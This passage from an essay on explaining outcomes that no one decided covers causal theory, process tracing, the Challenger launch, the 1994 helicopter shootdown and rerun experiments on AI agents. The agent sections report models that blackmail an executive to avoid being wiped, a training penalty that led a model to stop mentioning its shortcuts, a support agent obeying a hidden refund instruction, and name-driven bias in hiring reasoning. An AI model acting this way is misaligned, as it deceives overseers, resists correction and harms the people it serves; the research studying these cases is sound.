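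The researchers used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlation between the estimated and reported weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Versions without the training could not guess the weights, and their correlations were close to zero. After the researchers trained the models on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75 for characters that these examples had not covered. The models also got better at reporting preferences that nobody had trained into them, with the correlation for GPT-4o rising from 0.46 to 0.71.

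These figures are not far below those for people, but they do not show that the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe his tastes correctly. The tests covered only simple choices by two models from 2024.

When researchers let models explain their choices freely, the answers resemble those of the shoppers. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the attributes that models mentioned broadly matched the ones that influenced their choices, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But a hotel's position on the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence on the choices and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model mentioned the brand in up to 55% of its reasons, although brand had almost no effect.

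In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) gave seven models, most of them small, lists of five invented doctors with randomly varied details and collected 40,068 responses. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31.4 percentage points. A woman's name increased it by 2.5 points, and coming first on the list increased it as much as cutting the fee by $11. At most 0.03% of the models' stated reasons mentioned gender or ethnicity.

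The models had only a sentence or two to give their reasons, so they would leave out small influences. An effect of 2.5 points might not have changed any particular recommendation that a patient asked about. But it matters to doctors as a group, and nobody could have found it by reading the explanations.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can make a model's reasoning less informative by accident. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from the safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more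 common.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably responsible. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

Companies can do much the same to their staff. Many employees in Takahashi's surveys let instructions lapse. If a company punished everyone who wrote down that they had ignored an instruction, its files would soon contain fewer admissions, but its employees might ignore just as many instructions.

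Written reasoning may also become less important to how models work. *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September 2026, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. According to the report, this had not so far caused a problem in practice.

### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

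John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. When a judge or a doctor explains a decision, we accept an account of the considerations behind it and do not ask how their neurons produced it. Zerilli and colleagues thought the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for an algorithm. The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs support part of their argument, because they show that human explanations also leave out influences that mattered.

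Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations require more transparency from algorithms than from people, and gave automated transport as an example. Scale is one reason to agree with them. A driver with a blind spot endangers the people near one car, but the same fault in a program may be in every car that runs it. Similarly, a slight preference for the first name on a list matters more in a model that advises millions of patients than in one receptionist.

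Uwe Peters, also writing in 2022, objected to the premise that people and algorithms are equally opaque. He argued that people often act in line with a reason after giving it, which makes the reason a better guide to their later conduct than an AI system's explanation. The changes of preference after choice blindness fit this argument, but they also show that people can adjust their behaviour to fit a reason that was false to begin with.

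Zerilli and colleagues are persuasive about what should count as an answer. A patient who asks why an assistant recommended a certain doctor wants to hear about ratings and fees, and a complete description of the computation would not help her. But we can reasonably demand better evidence for the answer from a machine, because better evidence is available. Gillani and Baig could give a model thousands of lists, with every doctor's details varied at random, and measure how much each detail mattered. Nobody can do this with a receptionist, who would get tired, remember the earlier lists and guess the purpose of the test.

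It would be unfair to expect a company to list every influence on a purchase when no individual buyer could do so. But a company can record what people considered before they chose, while a person who wrote nothing down has only memory. It makes sense to ask a company for those records, at least for decisions important enough to justify keeping them.

Even a careful record omits what its writer didn't notice. If the furniture maker's buyer had noted her reasons for every order, she would have written about price and quality, and probably never about where suppliers appeared on the list. But the ordering software could have stored each list as she saw it. If suppliers regularly lost orders after moving to the second page, even when their prices and delivery times hadn't changed, the hinge firm's owner would have evidence of a cause that the buyer could not have reported.

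## What can be explained when no one decided?

The order of a list can help explain what a buyer bought even if she never noticed the order. Something can also be explained when nobody decided it. Nobody put the biggest of the Hawaiian Islands at the eastern end of the chain, but geologists can explain why it is there. *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) attributes the islands to a series of undersea eruptions, caused by the Pacific plate moving across a hot spot in the earth's mantle. The easternmost island is the youngest, and it is the biggest because it has had less time to erode.

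The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. That history is usually long. A car crash may result from an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of these has causes of its own. Someone who asks why an organization did something wants only part of such a history, and which part depends on the question.

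### Why this rather than that?

According to a well-known story, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that he did it because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, sweet shops. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a "why" question comes with a set of alternatives, even if the asker doesn't state them. A *contrast case* is the alternative in "why this rather than that?", and it determines what an explanation must account for.

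Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

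Lipton proposes that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should look for a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains the contrast. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. Lewis had asked only for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lipton objects that this is too easy to satisfy, since Smith's syphilis could never have caused Jones's paresis.

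Likewise, late deliveries only explain why the furniture maker dropped the hinge firm rather than its screw supplier if the screws came on time. This holds whether or not anyone decided to drop the hinge firm, because the difference between the two suppliers' histories could be a message or a date rather than a decision.

Real cases usually contain several differences, and Lipton leaves open how to handle them, especially when they have opposing effects. He also points out that ideally we would compare Smith with the disease to Smith without it. Nobody can do that, so we compare him with Jones instead.

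Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation involves a contrast. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, considers this merely a dispute about language.

### Changing one thing at a time

The philosopher James Woodward gave a general test for causes in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention changes X from outside and can affect Y only through X. For example, a barometer's needle often falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down would not produce a storm, so the falling needle does not cause the storm.

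The hinge firm's late deliveries may be like the barometer. Suppose small suppliers tend to deliver late, and the furniture maker drops small suppliers even when they deliver on time. Its files will then show that most of the suppliers it dropped were late, but a small supplier that became punctual would still lose its contract. Size is therefore a *difference-maker* here and delivery time is not, because a difference-maker is a factor whose change would have changed the outcome, relative to a stated contrast case.

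The law often uses a simpler test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred *but for* it. This test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a match. If either alone would have been enough, the forest would still have burned without the other, so neither counts as a cause of the fire under the but-for test.

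The same could happen at the furniture maker if the finance department blocked the hinge firm's account on the morning that the head of purchasing struck the firm off her list. Each could truthfully tell the firm's owner that the orders would have stopped anyway.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of an *actual cause* to deal with such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, a fact *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome *O* if it meets three conditions:

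1. *X* = *x* is true and *O* happened.
2. There is another value *x*′, and a set of other facts *W* = *w* that were true at the time, such that [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬*O*. In words, if we change *X* to *x*′ and hold *W* at its actual value, *O* does not happen.
3. *X* contains nothing superfluous.

*X* can combine several facts. The lightning and the match together are a cause of the fire, since removing both would have prevented it, and each is part of that cause. The two earlier versions of the definition count the lightning as a cause by itself, because they also let us imagine that the arsonist had not dropped the match.

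Holding some facts fixed helps when one event causes an outcome that another would have caused soon after. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so by the but-for test Suzy's throw is not a cause. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Likewise, if finance blocked the hinge firm's account on Monday and the head of purchasing would have dropped the firm on Tuesday, finance's block is the cause.

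The definition also covers votes. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, no single voter could have changed the result by switching sides, but eight supporters could have. Any eight supporters are therefore a cause of the victory, and each supporter is part of such a cause.

Researchers still dispute the definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but reports that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account, and it compares twelve formal definitions. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. What counts as a cause can also depend on which facts the investigator includes. If we add to the forest example whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, then under Halpern's version the lightning and the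 match are each a cause by themselves.

### One route or many

Halpern also discusses a train that approaches a switch in the tracks. An engineer flips the switch, and the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join again further on, so the train arrives either way. The engineer's action explains which route the train took, but not why it arrived.

An *actual-sequence* explanation describes the steps that led to an outcome. A *robust* explanation shows that many different sequences would have led to the same outcome. *Singular and generic causal assertions* (2009) applies this distinction to the First World War. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand was part of the actual sequence that led to war. But if conflicts of interest, military planning and an arms race had already made war inevitable, something else would have set it off.

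Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit use the example of a closed glass flask that cracks when the water in it boils. One particular molecule broke the glass, but the temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. They think both explanations are worth having, because the first describes how the crack happened and the second shows that it would have happened even if that molecule had been elsewhere. Sterelny (1996), in *Explanatory pluralism in evolutionary biology*, similarly argues that a higher-level explanation can preserve information that a more detailed one would lose about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

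In *Contingency and History* (2016), Sterelny asks why some historical developments are robust and others fragile. Processes that involve a whole population under fairly stable institutions are an important source of robustness, while command-and-control institutions are an important source of fragility. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Khrushchev could raise the Soviet Union's demands after reading one newspaper column because he was in command.

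The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished *triggering* causes from *structuring* causes. When someone presses a key and a cursor moves, the key press is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the building and programming of the computer, which made that key move the cursor instead of, say, printing a page. In an organization, a message may trigger an outcome because of a rule that somebody wrote years earlier. That person may have had a reason for the rule even if nobody had a reason for the outcome.

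### How AI agents might drop a supplier

In an invented example, the furniture maker is now run by AI agents. On the last day of each quarter, its purchasing agent revises the list of approved suppliers, working through messages from the other agents in the order they arrive. One evening the hinge firm is no longer on the list, although the agents never discussed in their messages whether to drop it.

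The company saved the whole system's state that morning, including the agents' memories and undelivered messages. Investigators restart the system from that state 100 times, shuffling the order of the messages each time. The results depend on how the company works, so this section considers two versions of the company.

In one version, the company has a *sales rule*. Any firm that sells the company less than €80,000 worth of goods a year comes off the list when the purchasing agent opens that firm's file, unless an agent asks for an exception. The purchasing agent's performance score goes up when the list gets shorter, so it has an incentive not to ask. The hinge firm, which sells €60,000 a year, comes off the list in 94 of the 100 reruns.

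In the other version, the company has no sales rule but has a *full list*. The purchasing agent fills the list's 30 places as requests come in and ignores any that arrive once it is full. The design agent asks for the hinge firm. This time the firm comes off the list in only 38 of the 100 reruns.

Based on 100 reruns, the true rates probably lie between 88% and 97% under the sales rule and between 29% and 48% with the full list. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

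Under the sales rule, the order of the messages hardly matters, so the exact sequence of that day's events cannot be the main explanation. In the log, a report on slow-moving stock led the purchasing agent to open the hinge firm's file, which triggered the removal. In most reruns, some other message leads to the removal.

But the sales rule was in force in all 94 reruns, so they do not show that it was responsible. To test that, the investigators remove the rule and shuffle the messages again, and the firm comes off the list in 12 of 100 reruns. When they restore the rule but remove the reward for a short list, the firm comes off in 17. The rule and the incentive are both difference-makers, and together they explain why the company dropped the firm rather than kept it.

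In the case of the full list, the investigators first check whether the agents would behave the same way twice. They rerun the day 100 times with the messages in their original order, and the firm comes off the list in 97 reruns, so the agents' randomness matters little. Then they sort the shuffled reruns by when the design agent's request arrives. The firm comes off the list in 36 of the 39 reruns where the request arrives after the list is full, but in only 2 of the 61 where it arrives before. On the actual day, the request arrived after the list was full, which explains why the company dropped the firm, although the timing mattered only because the list was limited to 30 places.

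The answers change if the hinge firm's owner asks why the company dropped him rather than another supplier. Suppose the screw supplier also sells less than €80,000 a year but kept its place. The sales rule applied to both firms, so it cannot explain the difference. The assembly agent had asked for an exception for the screws, and its request happened to arrive before the purchasing agent opened the supplier's file. In the shuffled reruns, the screw supplier comes off the list 52 times. The rule and the incentive still explain why the hinge firm lost its place, but the screw supplier kept its place because of timing.

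With the full list, suppose the owner asks why the company dropped him rather than its oak supplier. The oak supplier stays on the list in all 100 reruns, because nobody else sells oak and six agents ask for it. So although he lost his place because of timing, there is a stable explanation for why the company dropped him and not the oak supplier.

### Rerunning real agents

Researchers have begun to run experiments like this on AI models, including reasoning models in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's main scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant is given information that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models then blackmail him, and their reasoning may include the statement that their survival takes precedence over ethics.

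The researchers took 20 cases of blackmail from each of four models. For every sentence of the reasoning, they restarted the model 100 times from just before that sentence and recorded what it did. A model may drop an idea and return to it later, so they also repeated the process until the idea no longer reappeared.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed how likely the model was to resort to blackmail. The change, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was between about 0.001 and 0.003. A shift from a 50% chance to a 54% chance gives about 0.003. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan had a larger effect.

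Macar and colleagues suggest that the model's talk of survival was mostly a rationalization, but they don't consider the result definitive. Their method tests only the written sentences, and a model might be influenced by something it doesn't write down. We would also expect a small effect if the model had several motives and any one of them was enough, as when lightning and a match could each have started the same fire.

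The same study shows that a stated consideration can affect a decision without fully explaining it. A small model decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and the researchers changed only the name on each résumé. Sentences that described a candidate as overqualified strongly pushed the model towards refusing. But the name affected which considerations came up, and this effect accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference between candidates with stereotypically Black women's names and those with white men's names. "Overqualified" could be the model's real reason for refusing a candidate, even though the name helped cause that reason to come up.

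The results also depend on how researchers intervene. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written themselves to discourage blackmail, the effects were mostly close to zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. An investigator who edits an agent's messages clumsily may therefore wrongly conclude that the messages did not matter.

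*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies reruns to agents that take many steps. In one example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and sends a confirmation. Shah's program keeps everything before a chosen step, reruns the agent from that step many times, and measures how often it still issues the refund.

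Redoing an early step also gives the agent another chance at the later decision, so the early step seems to matter even when it doesn't. Shah therefore looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which a fresh attempt still makes a clear difference to the outcome. In the refund case, this is the decision to refund.

However, a point of commitment need not be a decision about the outcome. In the company with the full list, it might be the request that filled the last place with a paint supplier. The agent that sent it had no view on hinges.

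Shah also handles failures that need two mistakes. Suppose an agent repeats each mistake 30% of the time when it redoes that step. The failure then recurs 9% of the time if the agent redoes both steps, 30% if it redoes only one, and always if it redoes neither. A mistake adds 21 percentage points if we count it first and 70 if we count it second. Each mistake's average, 45.5 points, is its *Shapley value*. In an artificial test with these probabilities, Shah's program estimated 44 points for one mistake and 45 for the other. This shows that the calculation works when the answer is known, which is rarely the case in a real organization.

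Reading a transcript is a poor substitute for such tests. Shah cites a benchmark of failures in groups of AI agents, where the best method identified the step responsible only about 14% of the time. Counting what appears in transcripts can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that replies from online services carried 84.9% of successful attacks on AI agents. But such replies carried the attack in 84.6% of all the tasks, so their share of the successes is not evidence that they are especially dangerous.

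Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several methods that rerun groups of agents. One, DoVer, edits a plan or a message at a saved point and lets the agents continue. They also cite an experiment in which AI agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. When researchers replaced most of the agents' record of earlier rounds with an invented history of cooperation, one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, though weaker models changed less. For the methods they surveyed, no one had reported measuring whether the restored system behaved like the original.

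Their own test shows why such a check is needed. They saved 24 states of a system whose tools failed at random, then continued from each one using a fixed program in place of an AI model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in every case, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the fault.

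### The limits of reruns

An investigator may be unable to rerun the same system because the company that supplies the model has replaced it. Shah notes that a model running on a provider's servers can also give different answers to the same input, even at settings meant to remove randomness. In that case, investigators can compare only how often an outcome occurs.

Conditions outside the company change as well, and some actions cannot be repeated safely. A rerun should not send real orders, so investigators have to simulate the suppliers and partly guess their replies. If the hinge firm's owner would have phoned to complain, a simulation without that call tests a slightly different situation. Investigators can also call the result robust only against the changes they tried. The 94 reruns don't show what the furniture maker would have done if the price of steel had doubled.

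Cost is another obstacle. At 100 reruns per sentence, a 50-sentence piece of reasoning needs 5,000 reruns, and a day's work by a dozen agents could contain thousands of sentences. Macar and colleagues think their method currently suits later analysis better than live monitoring. A company could save money by rerunning only from the few points that seem most important, but it might miss an important one that nobody suspected.

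Even if reruns were easy and perfect, they would show only what the outcome depended on. With the full list, it depended on when a message arrived, and nobody had chosen anything for that reason. Under the sales rule, it depended on a rule that somebody wrote, perhaps to save paperwork or perhaps to get rid of small suppliers. The hinge firm would come off the list 94 times in 100 whichever purpose the rule's author had, so its owner could not learn the purpose from the reruns.

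## How can investigators trace an outcome that no one chose?

Reruns cannot show what the person who wrote a rule wanted, and nobody can rerun a company staffed by people. An investigator who has only files and witnesses can use *process tracing*, which means testing competing causal explanations of a single case against evidence about its intermediate steps. Detectives and historians have long done something like this, and political scientists have tried to make it an explicit procedure. However, Collier (2011) complained in *Understanding Process Tracing* that scholars often invoke the method without understanding it well or applying it rigorously.

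Suppose the owner wants to know why the furniture maker, when people still ran it, started turning away every small supplier. Five changes to its rules had that effect, and he can think of two explanations. On the *deliberate* account, the purchasing director wanted to get rid of small suppliers and pushed through at least one of the changes for that purpose. On the *accretion* account, nobody wanted this, and each change was meant only to solve a problem the company had at the time.

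He then works out what traces each account would have left. If there was a plan, the director must have been involved in some of the changes, and she may have written down why. If there wasn't, the papers should be about bankruptcies, fire exits and split orders, and somebody may have been surprised when the first small firm complained. He searches for these traces and notes where he looked and found nothing. Finally, he asks how much more likely his findings would be under one account than under the other.

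Investigators should list the traces to look for before they start searching, because the owner already knows that the rules shut out small firms. Hindsight bias could make almost any old memo about small firms look like part of a plan.

In an article in *Sociological Methods and Research*, Mahoney distinguishes three things that such tests can help establish: that an early event took place, that the outcome occurred, and that the first caused the second. The owner might prove that the director disliked small suppliers and that the company stopped taking them on, without proving that her dislike contributed to the change.

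### Four tests

Process tracers classify a piece of evidence by whether finding it is necessary for an account to be true, and whether finding it is sufficient to establish the account. These are examples for the deliberate account:

| Test | Is passing necessary? | Is passing sufficient? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The director once complained about small suppliers' paperwork |
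| Hoop | Yes | No | The director had a hand in at least one of the five changes |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | The director wrote to a colleague that she had ordered the software change to keep small firms out |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Complete and candid records of all five changes show that she meant one of them to keep small firms out |

Failing a hoop test rules out an account. For example, if the director joined the company after the fifth change, she did not plan any of the changes. But passing the test proves little, because a purchasing director helps make most purchasing rules.

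Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but an explanation can be true without it. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, gives the example of a murder suspect found holding a recently fired gun. Many murderers put the gun away before anyone arrives, so not finding one only weakens the case against a suspect. The site also notes that doubly decisive evidence, which supports one explanation and rules out the others, is rarely available. This is plausible, since few companies keep records that are both complete and candid.

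In practice, the categories of test blur. The director might have asked a subordinate to propose a change for her, so her name would be missing from the file even though the plan was hers. Its absence would then be only a straw in the wind, which weakly counts against her involvement, rather than a failed hoop test, which would rule it out.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' theorem allows for such doubts by replacing "necessary" and "sufficient" with probabilities. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, which sets out the method step by step, treats these probabilities as rational degrees of belief given an investigator's limited information.

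The numbers here are only illustrative. The owner starts by giving the deliberate account and the accretion account a probability of 50% each. He then looks for a memo, dated before the software change, that gives keeping out small firms as the reason for it. If the deliberate account is true, he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that such a memo exists, because executives often don't write down their reasons. If the accretion account is true, he puts the chance at 0.1, because somebody might have suggested the idea in a memo that nobody acted on. If he finds the memo, the probability of the deliberate account becomes:

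(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

If he searches everywhere and there is no memo, it becomes:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

Finding the memo multiplies the odds of a deliberate decision by six, while its absence divides them by only 2.25, so the memo is closer to a smoking-gun test than a hoop test.

The 31% assumes a complete search. If the company has lost half its files, the owner would have only a 0.3 chance of finding a memo under the deliberate account and a 0.05 chance under the accretion account. Finding one would still raise the probability to 86%, but not finding one would lower it only to 42%. A missing memo is even weaker evidence if the director is secretive. If the chance that she would write one was 0.15, a complete search that finds nothing leaves the probability at 49%, almost where it started.

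Further evidence changes the odds again if it is independent. A second find with the same ratio of six to one would raise the probability from 86% to 97%. But a board paper that only quotes the memo adds almost nothing, because its author learned about the plan from the memo.

People can also disagree about the starting point. The sociologist Harold Wilensky thought that too many critics "see diabolical plots where there is only drift", and someone who agrees with him would start well below 50%. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, quotes this remark and also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two (12%). That 12% is a possible starting point, though misconduct by public bodies may be a poor guide to a furniture maker's purchasing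 rules. A supplier who has dealt with the director for years might start at 80%.

| Starting probability of a deliberate decision | After finding the memo | After a full search finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 44% | 6% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |
| 80% | 96% | 64% |

People who start with different beliefs can still agree on how much the memo should change their minds. They can use the calculation to find where they disagree, but not to determine who is right about the director.

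The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two accounts is true. A *2019 Addendum* to Collier's article notes that rival explanations can both be true. For example, the director might have planned the software change but had nothing to do with the other four. The owner's definitions cover this case because they count even one planned change as deliberate, but a looser choice between "a plan" and "small steps" would not cover it. *Understanding Bayesianism* replies to researchers who doubt that the Bayesian method is worth the effort, partly by clarifying when hypotheses have to exclude each other and how to compare more than two.

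### The Challenger launch

Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle Challenger is probably the most thorough study of how an organization drifted into a bad outcome. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan had been looking for a case in which an organization broke its own rules. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

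On this account, NASA needed frequent launches because commercial satellite companies paid for them. Engineers at the booster rocket contractor warned that launching in unusually cold weather was risky. NASA's managers ignored them to stay on schedule and broke the rules about passing safety concerns up the hierarchy.

To test this, Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to the launch, using interviews, hearing transcripts and more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, including over 9,000 pages of depositions. When she compared the managers' actions with NASA's written procedures, she found that the supposed violations had followed the rules.

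She instead found the *normalization of deviance*. Each time boosters came back damaged, the engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk, then found a local cause, fixed it and classified the remaining risk as acceptable. The boosters from the next flights often came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm their analysis. Over the years they accepted more and more damage, though each decision looked reasonable given the previous one.

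Vaughan also explains why nobody stopped this. Pressure to save money and time discouraged the engineers from halting flights for long tests, and following every procedure reassured them that their assessments were right. Outsiders reviewed each launch, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, so they relied on what the engineers told them about the boosters.

Identifiable people made the decision to launch. On the evening before, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. The contractor's engineers recommended waiting, but NASA managers found errors in their hastily prepared charts. The contractor's staff then left the line to confer, and senior managers overruled the engineers. People at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people there expected the launch to be called off. But nobody had decided, that night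 or earlier, to let the amount of acceptable damage grow over the years.

Vaughan's finding that managers followed the rules removes the main evidence that they calculated the risk and accepted it. It does not refute that account, because a manager can knowingly risk people's lives and still follow procedure. Two other findings also count against the account. All but one of the contractor's engineers left the discussion expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. Before the disaster, nobody had compared temperature with damage across all the launches. Two investigators did so afterward and found a clear correlation. Managers who had calculated the risk would probably have wanted that comparison.

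The engineers had reason to say afterwards that they had not expected a disaster, so the documents from before 1986 are better evidence. Vaughan argues that the pressure to launch mattered more than the official account suggested, because it influenced what engineers and managers thought was sensible.

### The helicopters over Iraq

The investigators of the 1994 shootdown in Iraq found mistakes almost everywhere they looked. According to a 1997 report by the GAO, an investigative agency of the US Congress, an American radar plane called an AWACS was flying over Turkey to provide warning and control for the operation's aircraft. These included the two Black Hawk helicopters that the F-15 pilots mistook for Iraqi ones.

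Military and civilian investigators spent almost two years on the shootdown, and the Pentagon's 21-volume report described errors by nearly everyone involved, from the general in command to the pilots. The inquiries found no culprit and no decisive evidence. Snook (2002), an army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, had their results to work with in *Friendly Fire*. He did not think that one person's failure explained the shootdown, though recklessness or negligence might seem the obvious cause.

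Snook gives separate accounts of the individuals, the groups and the organization, and completes the explanation with a mechanism called *practical drift*, in which practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work while assuming that the others still follow them. This may do no harm for years, until everyone's safety depends on all the units following the same rules.

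Some of the testimony fits this well. According to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, investigators asked members of the AWACS crew whose job it was to track the helicopters. One said they didn't know, and another, Captain Jim Wang, answered, "No one is responsible." Wang was later the only person to face a court-martial, so he had an interest in saying this, but his colleague's answer supports his.

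The failure of so many separate precautions on the same day is an argument against blaming a single person. One pilot's carelessness cannot explain why the AWACS crew did not know who was tracking the helicopters. The lack of conclusive evidence of negligence is a weaker argument, since several people might have been negligent without leaving such evidence.

Leveson, Allen and Storey, however, applied a different model to the same shootdown. In it, accidents happen because there is too little control over safety at each level of a system, from the people who operate it to those who oversee them. An investigator would expect unclear responsibilities and crews who departed from written procedure under either this model or practical drift, so finding these does not help to choose between the two.

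Dated records might help investigators distinguish practical drift from inadequate control. Practical drift implies that crews once followed the procedures more closely than they did by April 1994, whereas control could have been inadequate from the start. Drift would be more likely if logs showed that crews followed the rules in the first year and then less closely in each later year. Even then, both explanations could be right, since drift is one way for an organization to lose control over safety.

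### Blaming an agent and a step

Groups of AI agents usually leave written logs, and researchers have tried to automate the search of these logs for what went wrong. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts had marked the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. Automated methods have to identify both, and the best method at first found the right step only about 14% of the time.

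*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of why such outcomes are hard to trace. A group of agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. One agent's code correctly produced Braintree and Honolulu, but another agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A good method has to identify the misreading as the source of the error, rather than the code or the agent that passed the mistake on.

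Methods have improved a good deal since then. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a program to find the decisive step from a language model's internal activity as it reads the log. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which went through the log step by step without special training. These are the percentages of runs in which each method named the right step:

| | Who&When, teams built by an algorithm | Who&When, team built by hand | Who&When Pro |
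|---|---|---|---|
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |

Guo and colleagues compared eight strategies on five sets of runs from the two benchmarks. Their own method, which checks how agents use the information they receive from one another, matched or beat the others at identifying the right step on every set. It identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a model that judged the whole log at once. A method can also identify the right agent but miss the step. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best combination of methods identified the right agent 72.3% of the time but the right step only 50.0% of the time.

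The failures in Who&When happened naturally, whereas *Who&When Pro* created its 12,326 failures by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. ReCast did better on these failures partly because it had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and random choice also does better on them. But GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, still named the right step far more often than on natural failures. One likely reason is that each run in Who&When Pro has a known error that was deliberately inserted. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already get nearly all of them right.

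### Is there one decisive step?

Who&When's definition of a decisive error resembles the reruns of the furniture maker's agents. Take a failed run, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it the same, and let the system continue from there. If the run now succeeds, the error at step *t* was decisive. The root cause is the earliest decisive error:

*t*\* = min {*t* : the error at step *t* is decisive}

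Jin and colleagues call this step "unique by definition", but a run may have no earliest decisive error at all. Suppose one agent uses an outdated price, another misreads the quantity, and either mistake is enough to make the final bill wrong. Correcting only one would still leave the bill wrong, so neither is decisive and the run has no root cause. The but-for test had the same problem with the lightning and the match. If instead the bill is wrong only because both agents made mistakes, correcting either mistake would have made it right, and the earlier one counts as the root cause under the definition.

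The definition also requires a clear test of success. A question about presidents' birthplaces has a right answer, but people at the furniture maker might disagree about whether dropping the hinge firm was a failure.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested whether experts agree on which steps cause a failure. Three specialists independently examined every step in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one of them blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8% and only one blamed 56.1%. In one example, an analyst faults an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable way to begin. They disagree because each compares the run with a different idea of how it should have gone, which amounts to using a different contrast case.

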